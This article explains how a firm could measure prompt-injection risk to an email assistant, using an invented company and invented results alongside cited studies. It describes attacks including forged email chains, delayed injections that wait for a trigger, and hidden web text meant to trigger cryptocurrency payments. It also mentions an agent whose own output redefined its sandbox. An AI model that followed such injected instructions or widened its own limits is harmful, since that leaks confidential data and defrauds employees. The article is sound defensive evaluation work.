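A company has to test its own agent to learn how often attacks on it would succeed, because counts of injections on the web don't measure this and a vendor's benchmark uses different tools and files. Suppose a firm with 2,000 employees builds an assistant that reads an employee's email, searches the firm's files and sends replies. The firm and its test results are invented, but the methods come from published work.

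The assistant can access private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out, so it has all three elements of Willison's "lethal trifecta". The model's vendor has trained the model to resist injections. The firm adds a detector that scans incoming email and withholds suspicious messages from the model. It also uses ordinary software to enforce a send rule. Once the assistant has opened an internal file or another email thread, it can't email anyone outside the firm for the rest of the session. Opening files that their owners have cleared for outsiders, such as price lists, doesn't trigger the rule.

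The firm decided against letting employees approve blocked messages because the testers in Anthropic's coding study approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

### A claim that a test can refute

"Protected against prompt injection" is too vague to test. The firm instead writes down a claim that could turn out to be false:

> When the assistant runs this model version and this detector version with the send rule on, an outsider who knows the design and makes up to 200 attempts by email gets confidential text out of the firm in fewer than 1% of scenarios.

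The claim applies to a named model version because vendors update models after release. It covers only email, including attachments the assistant may later find through file search. The outsider can practice on a copy of the assistant but can't see the victim's mailbox.

*AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, reports the success rate for each scenario by number of attempts, and cites earlier advice to state how many attempts were allowed whenever a rate is reported. The firm chose 200 attempts because most of Nasr and colleagues' searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The firm also records the success rate after one, ten and 50 attempts, so readers can see whether it was still rising when the test ended.

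*LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents, counts an attack as successful only if it achieves a concrete goal, such as sending out a summary of the user's email. The firm places a made-up secret in each test mailbox and checks whether it reaches the attacker's address. A person also reads the mail that the assistant sends to that address, because an exact search would miss a reworded secret.

The firm reports each type of harm separately because an average can hide which attacks succeed. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacks on an agent succeeded 57% of the time on average across five goals, but success rates varied widely between the goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files. An average could therefore look reassuring because attackers mostly failed at harmless tasks, or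 alarming because they succeeded only at those.

### Building the tests

The static set contains 600 attack emails, which the firm uses to check whether an update has made the assistant worse at resisting known attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, which also targeted an email assistant, is a good source of these emails. The firm changes the names and goals to suit its own business and then freezes the set.

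For the adaptive attack, the firm writes 300 scenarios, each combining an employee's request, a place for the injection and an attacker's goal. It puts injections only in places that an arbitrary attacker could reasonably reach, a condition Gray Swan set when it tested Reflection's Beam model on 85 recorded agent sessions (*Beam Model Technical Report*). Emails and attachments therefore qualify, but the chief executive's private notes do not. Some scenarios copy an attack from *LivePI*, in which a forged email chain makes theft look like an approved workflow.

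File search needs its own test scenarios. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* advises testers to put a malicious document through the real indexing process and confirm that the search finds it before testing the model's response. Otherwise, testers could mistake a failed search for resistance to the attack.

An attacking model then revises each injection for up to 200 attempts. The firm develops its attack methods on separate practice scenarios, so that the 300 test scenarios are new to the people who tuned the attacker. CAISI, working with the UK AI Security Institute, similarly developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know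 much about a victim's setup. The tests used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

The firm also hires 20 outside testers for two weeks and pays them for every leak they find. In Nasr and colleagues' study, people succeeded in cases where the automated search failed. Human testers concentrate on whatever looks weak, so their results are more useful for finding gaps than for estimating how often attacks succeed.

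Finally, the firm collects 400 ordinary tasks and 3,000 harmless emails from employees who agree to share them. Many of these emails contain instructions, such as a request to register for an event by Friday. Without emails like these, the test would miss the false alarms most likely to annoy employees.

### Testing each layer alone and all together

The firm runs the tests on the model alone, with each added safeguard separately, and with both together. At an assumed five cents per run, 200 attempts at each of 300 scenarios cost at most $3,000 per configuration, or $12,000 for all four. The attack counts in the table cover only leaks of confidential text.

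| Configuration | Static emails that worked, of 600 | Scenarios with a leak within 200 attempts, of 300 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2 | 66 | 372 |
| With detector | 1 | 39 | 364 |
| With send rule | 0 | 3 | 336 |
| With both | 0 | 2 | 330 |

The adaptive attacker succeeded against the model in 22% of scenarios, so the model needs mitigations more than the static results suggest. The detector reduced that rate by about two-fifths. The send rule stopped nearly all the leaks but also blocked 36 ordinary tasks, mostly replies to customers that needed information from an internal file.

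With the send rule on, adding the detector reduced leaks only from three to two, which could easily be chance. The firm still keeps the detector because the send rule doesn't stop other harms, such as fraudulent messages to colleagues. If leaks were the only concern, the firm might reasonably drop the detector so that the assistant could complete six more tasks.

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an "adaptive, isolated-variable" method from a study of 14 models. Isolating a variable means changing it while keeping everything else the same. The firm changes only its safeguards, keeping the model, tools and tasks constant. To compare 14 models fairly, a tester would change only the model and keep the safeguards constant.

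It is hard to make a test both adaptive and isolated, because an adaptive attacker writes different emails for each configuration, so the attack changes along with the safeguard. The firm therefore makes two comparisons. It first takes the emails that beat the model alone and replays them against the other configurations, which shows how many of them each safeguard blocks. It then lets the attacker start again with the same budget, which shows how much protection remains once the attacker can work around the safeguard. The table shows the results of the second comparison.

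An attacker can be stronger against some models than others, even with the same budget for each. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that comparisons between Claude and other models need caution because Gray Swan trained its attacker against Claude models. An attacker that has learned Claude's weaknesses may miss those of another model.

### When miss rates can be multiplied

The firm can multiply its layers' miss rates only if the layers fail independently, which was also in doubt for Anthropic's probes and classifier. In general, the chance that an attack gets past layers A and B is

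P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Suppose the firm collects 1,000 attack emails, of which 800 contain an obvious command and 200 read like ordinary business requests. Both the detector and the model's training do worse on the second type. To make the example as favorable as possible, suppose their failures are independent within each type of email.

| | Obvious commands | Business requests | All |
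|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| The detector misses | 16 (2%) | 100 (50%) | 116 (11.6%) |
| The model follows | 40 (5%) | 120 (60%) | 160 (16%) |
| Both fail | 0.8 (0.1%) | 60 (30%) | about 61 (6.1%) |

Of all attacks, 6.1% get past both layers, more than three times the 1.9% predicted by multiplying the overall miss rates of 11.6% and 16%. The rate is higher because the emails that the detector misses are mostly the ones that the model follows. An attacker who discovers this will send only business requests and succeed 30% of the time.

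Real mitigations can also share weaknesses. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Nassi, 2026) tested injections that do nothing until a condition chosen by the attacker is met. On nine production agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, these delayed injections succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, while direct commands succeeded in at most 3%. With only 30 trials per agent, the individual rates are imprecise, but chance can't explain the gap. The delay weakened two kinds of mitigation. Existing detectors often misjudged the delayed injections, and a model trained to resist injections followed 11.8% of them, though it followed no direct commands.

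Retraining detectors on delayed injections cut the attack success rate from 34.3% to about 8%. Nassi's own detector cut it to 3.0%, but its false positive rate was set at 5%, so it would withhold one harmless email in 20.

The firm measures how much its layers' failures overlap by running the same attacks with every layer recording its decision but blocking nothing. The send rule should share few weaknesses with the detector because its decision doesn't depend on the email's wording. The two leaks that occurred with both safeguards on happened instead because employees had wrongly cleared two confidential files for outsiders.

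### How much a clean result proves

A test with no successful attacks puts an upper limit on the true rate. If attacks succeed in a share p of all scenarios, the chance of finding no success in n randomly chosen scenarios is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, so the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. If attacks worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, one test in 20 would still find none. For larger tests, 3/n is a good approximation of this limit, where n is the number of scenarios.

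Anthropic made ten attempts in each scenario, or 1,290 in all. Putting n = 1,290 into the formula gives 0.23%, which is wrong because attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. More attempts give more information about those 129 scenarios but don't add new ones.

The correlation between attempts determines how much the repetition is worth. If each scenario has m attempts and any two of them have correlation ρ, then n attempts carry about as much information as

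n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0, all 1,290 count, and with ρ = 1, only 129 do. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in 11 scenarios, which implies a correlation of at least 0.35. If the same correlation held with safeguards on, the 1,290 attempts would be worth at most about 310 independent ones, and the upper limit on success per attempt would be about 1%. The 2.3% limits the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is more useful when an attacker can retry.

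Small tests leave far more uncertainty. In Anthropic's desktop test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of 14 scenarios, or 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 34%. If the true success rate were 0.2%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of one or more successes in 14 scenarios. If it were 34%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of one or none. A buyer can't tell from this result whether attacks work in almost no desktop scenarios or in a third of them.

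The firm first finds two leaks in 300 scenarios. The measured leak rate is 0.7%, but its upper limit is 2.1%, so the test doesn't support the claim that the leak rate is below 1%. The firm corrects the file labels and repeats the attack on 300 new scenarios. This time it finds no leaks, which gives an upper limit just below 1.0%. With one leak, it would have needed 473 scenarios to support the same claim. The firm also repeats the ordinary tasks with the corrected labels, and the assistant again completes 330 of them.

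The firm has to report both rounds. A system with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing such a test by luck. If the firm tested five changes that made no difference and published only the best result, it would have about a 23% chance of publishing a pass.

NIST recommends a more precise approach in AI 800-3, a 2026 report on the statistics of AI evaluations. The approach uses generalized linear mixed models, which can account for some test items being harder than others. NIST demonstrated it on 22 language models and three general benchmarks, none of which measured resistance to attacks. An evaluator with enough successful attacks to analyze could still use it here, because the repeated attempts also span easy and hard scenarios. If no attacks succeed, a simple limit is easier to explain and probably good enough.

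None of these limits covers attacks that nobody tried. The formula is valid only if future scenarios resemble the tested ones and future attackers are no better than the test attacker. A test of only direct commands that found no successes in 300 scenarios could give a limit of 1%, but that limit would not apply to delayed injections. OWASP AI Exchange therefore tells testers to report untested threats as findings. The firm reports that it did not test images, shared calendars or mail in languages other than English.

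### The harm that remains

David C's guidance for the NCSC assumes an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. The firm tests for this worst case by replacing the model with a script that tries every tool call an attacker might want. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing tool checks without the model because a rule that exists only in the system prompt can't be enforced against an injection. The script makes 5,000 attempts to send internal material outside the firm. The software blocks all of them except those using the wrongly labeled files. It blocks those too once the labels are corrected.

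The script can still do harm without breaking the rule. It can send a customer a false promise in the firm's name, write misleading summaries and email colleagues. Human testers found no way to leak confidential text, but in four of their 30 scenarios they made the assistant send a colleague a fraudulent request for payment. In response, the firm limits the assistant to ten internal messages an hour and marks each as automatic. This reduces how many people one injection can deceive, but it doesn't stop the first message.

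The assistant must also be unable to change the file labels or the send rule. At a conference that Poireault reported on, Fogel described cases in which an agent's own output had redefined the boundaries of its sandbox.

Even if the firm's 1% limit holds, the risk over a year could be substantial. If 50 determined attackers each faced a different scenario and had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the files. A 1% rate is too high for the payroll and legal folders, so the firm keeps them out of the assistant's search.

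### When to test again

The results apply to one configuration, so the firm decides in advance which changes require new tests.

| Change | Static set | Adaptive attack | Human testers | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt or detector setting | yes | yes | no | yes |
| New model version | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| New tool or source of content | yes, with new cases | yes, with new scenarios | yes | yes |
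| New kind of published attack | yes, with new cases | yes | no | no |
| No known change for three months | yes | yes | no | yes |

A new tool deserves the most attention because it can create a harm that no earlier scenario tested. If the firm gives the assistant access to calendars, for example, an attacker can use invitations to insert instructions and to send data out. The quarterly test covers changes that the firm didn't notice, such as a model update that kept the same model name.

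Small changes on the static set are hard to interpret. Suppose two of the 600 emails work on the model alone before an update and seven work after it. If the update made no difference, each of the nine successes was equally likely to come before or after it, and at least seven would come after it about 9% of the time. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the model got worse. It is still worth checking, because rerunning the seven emails 20 times each costs only $7 at the assumed price and would show whether the successes are repeatable.

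### Evidence from daily use

Tests before release can't show whether the safeguards stay switched on afterwards, so each week the firm sends 20 harmless test injections through its real mail system to randomly chosen mailboxes. Each contains instructions for the assistant to send an invented file to an outside address that the firm owns. If a faulty update disabled the detector for 5% of mailboxes, the chance of at least one test email reaching an affected mailbox would be 64% (1 − 0.95^20) in the first week and 98% within four weeks. These emails mainly check that the system is working, since a real attacker would write better ones.

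Logs can reveal attacks in progress. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly the model's full input and output, and watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack. If one sender's emails trigger the send rule five times in an hour, the firm can investigate before a later attempt succeeds. Full logs also contain a second copy of employees' private mail, so the firm restricts who can read them and deletes them after 30 days.

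A bug bounty adds attackers whom the firm didn't choose. To interpret a bounty with no reports, a reader needs to know how many people took part, how long they spent and how much they could have earned. If nobody skilled tried, the lack of reports is almost no evidence that the mitigations work.

The same is true of a year without known incidents. The expected number of known incidents is N × p × d, where N is the number of serious attacks, p is the chance that each succeeds and d is the chance that the firm notices a success. With 30 attacks, a 5% success rate and a 20% chance of noticing, the firm should expect 0.3 known incidents and has about a 74% chance of seeing none. If the attacks succeeded four times as often, the firm would have about a 30% chance of seeing none. A year without known incidents is therefore only weak evidence that the system has the lower success rate, and it is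 no evidence if nobody attacked the firm.

National and industry records have similar limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports on OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it wouldn't have made the list if OWASP had counted only incidents. OWASP argues that security teams work hard to stop injections, so "the public count understates the risk". That is plausible, but the count could also be low because most criminals still prefer easier methods. Some are trying injection, though, and Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

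### How the evidence compares with current guidance

The firm's procedure is closest to the one in the OWASP AI Exchange, which recommends tailoring attacks to the system, using the same model, tools and filters as in production, repeating each test, and checking that harmless inputs still work. It also recommends reporting how often an attack works instead of a single pass or fail. The firm adds a stated attempt budget and confidence limits. When the possible harm is severe, the guide gives little weight to how much effort an attack takes, because determined attackers will make that effort. By that standard, a low success rate within 200 attempts is not enough to justify giving the assistant access to the payroll folder.

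OWASP also emphasizes external enforcement. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, which is meant to extend its advice to enforcing rules while an agent runs. Steve Wilson, who founded its top-ten list, advised companies to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable limits on what it can access and do.

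NIST's guidance is stronger on measurement. CAISI, which is part of NIST, recommends adaptive attacks, separate results for each harm and repeated attempts. When it tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. But much of NIST's related work in 2026 began as drafts or requests for advice. In January, it asked for evidence on securing agents and said this might inform future guidelines (Federal Register, 2026). In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI sought comments on a draft until the end of March. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, from August, for organizations that want to build their own tests, including tests of agents.

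A vendor could fully follow some general advice on evaluations and still have no evidence about prompt injection. For example, in July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that excludes adversarial testing and tests of agents, though NAAIMES notes that many of the practices also apply to agents.

The NCSC's advice is mainly about design and operation. David C also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency published interim advice on August 20, recommending sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access while it prepares formal guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NCSC and agencies from the US, Canada and New Zealand, urges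 organizations to include agent risks in their existing security work. For the firm, that means the person who approves access to confidential files should also approve the assistant's access.

The firm and its model's vendor share responsibility for the result. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) assigns work on injection resistance to model developers, and sandboxing, limited access, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs to the companies that deploy agents. The Forum represents large AI developers, which benefit when customers accept part of the responsibility. The division is still reasonable here because only the firm knows which of its files are confidential.

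### The evidence on one page

Unless a row says otherwise, the results are for the assistant with the detector and the send rule on. All of them are invented.

| What the firm wants to know | Test | Result | 95% limits | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it resist known attacks? | 600 static emails | 0 worked | at best, up to 0.5% | new attacks; many emails resemble one another |
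| Does it resist an adaptive attacker? | 300 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 2 leaks before the labels were corrected | up to 2.1% | better attackers |
| Did correcting the labels help? | 300 new scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0 leaks | up to 1.0% | images, calendars, other languages |
| What can skilled people find? | 20 testers, two weeks, 30 scenarios | no leaks; fraudulent internal mail in 4 scenarios | none, because testers chose their targets | longer attacks |
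| What if an attacker controls the model? | 5,000 scripted tool calls | none sent internal material outside after the correction | none, because the calls were not a random sample | future labeling errors |
| Does it still do its job? | 400 ordinary tasks | 330 completed, compared with 372 for the model alone | 78% to 86% | unusual jobs |
| How often does the detector flag harmless mail? | 3,000 harmless emails | 6 flagged (0.2%) | 0.07% to 0.44% | mail from new customers |
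| Are the safeguards still on? | 20 planted emails a week | all blocked | none | faults that affect few mailboxes |

A buyer who can't run all these tests can ask a vendor for the same information:

- Which model version, tools and safeguards did you test, and are they the ones we would receive?
- What did the attacker know, how many attempts did it have in each scenario, and did it revise its attacks after your safeguards blocked them?
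- Did you train the model against the same attacker, or train the attacker against a different company's model?
- In how many separate scenarios did at least one attack succeed, and what are the confidence limits?
- What are the results for our surface and for each type of harm?
- How does each safeguard perform alone, and which attacks get past all of them?
- How many ordinary tasks fail because of the safeguards, and how often do they flag harmless content?
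- If an attacker took complete control of the model, what could it read, change or send?
- Which changes make you repeat the tests, and will you tell us if the results get worse?
- What haven't you tested?
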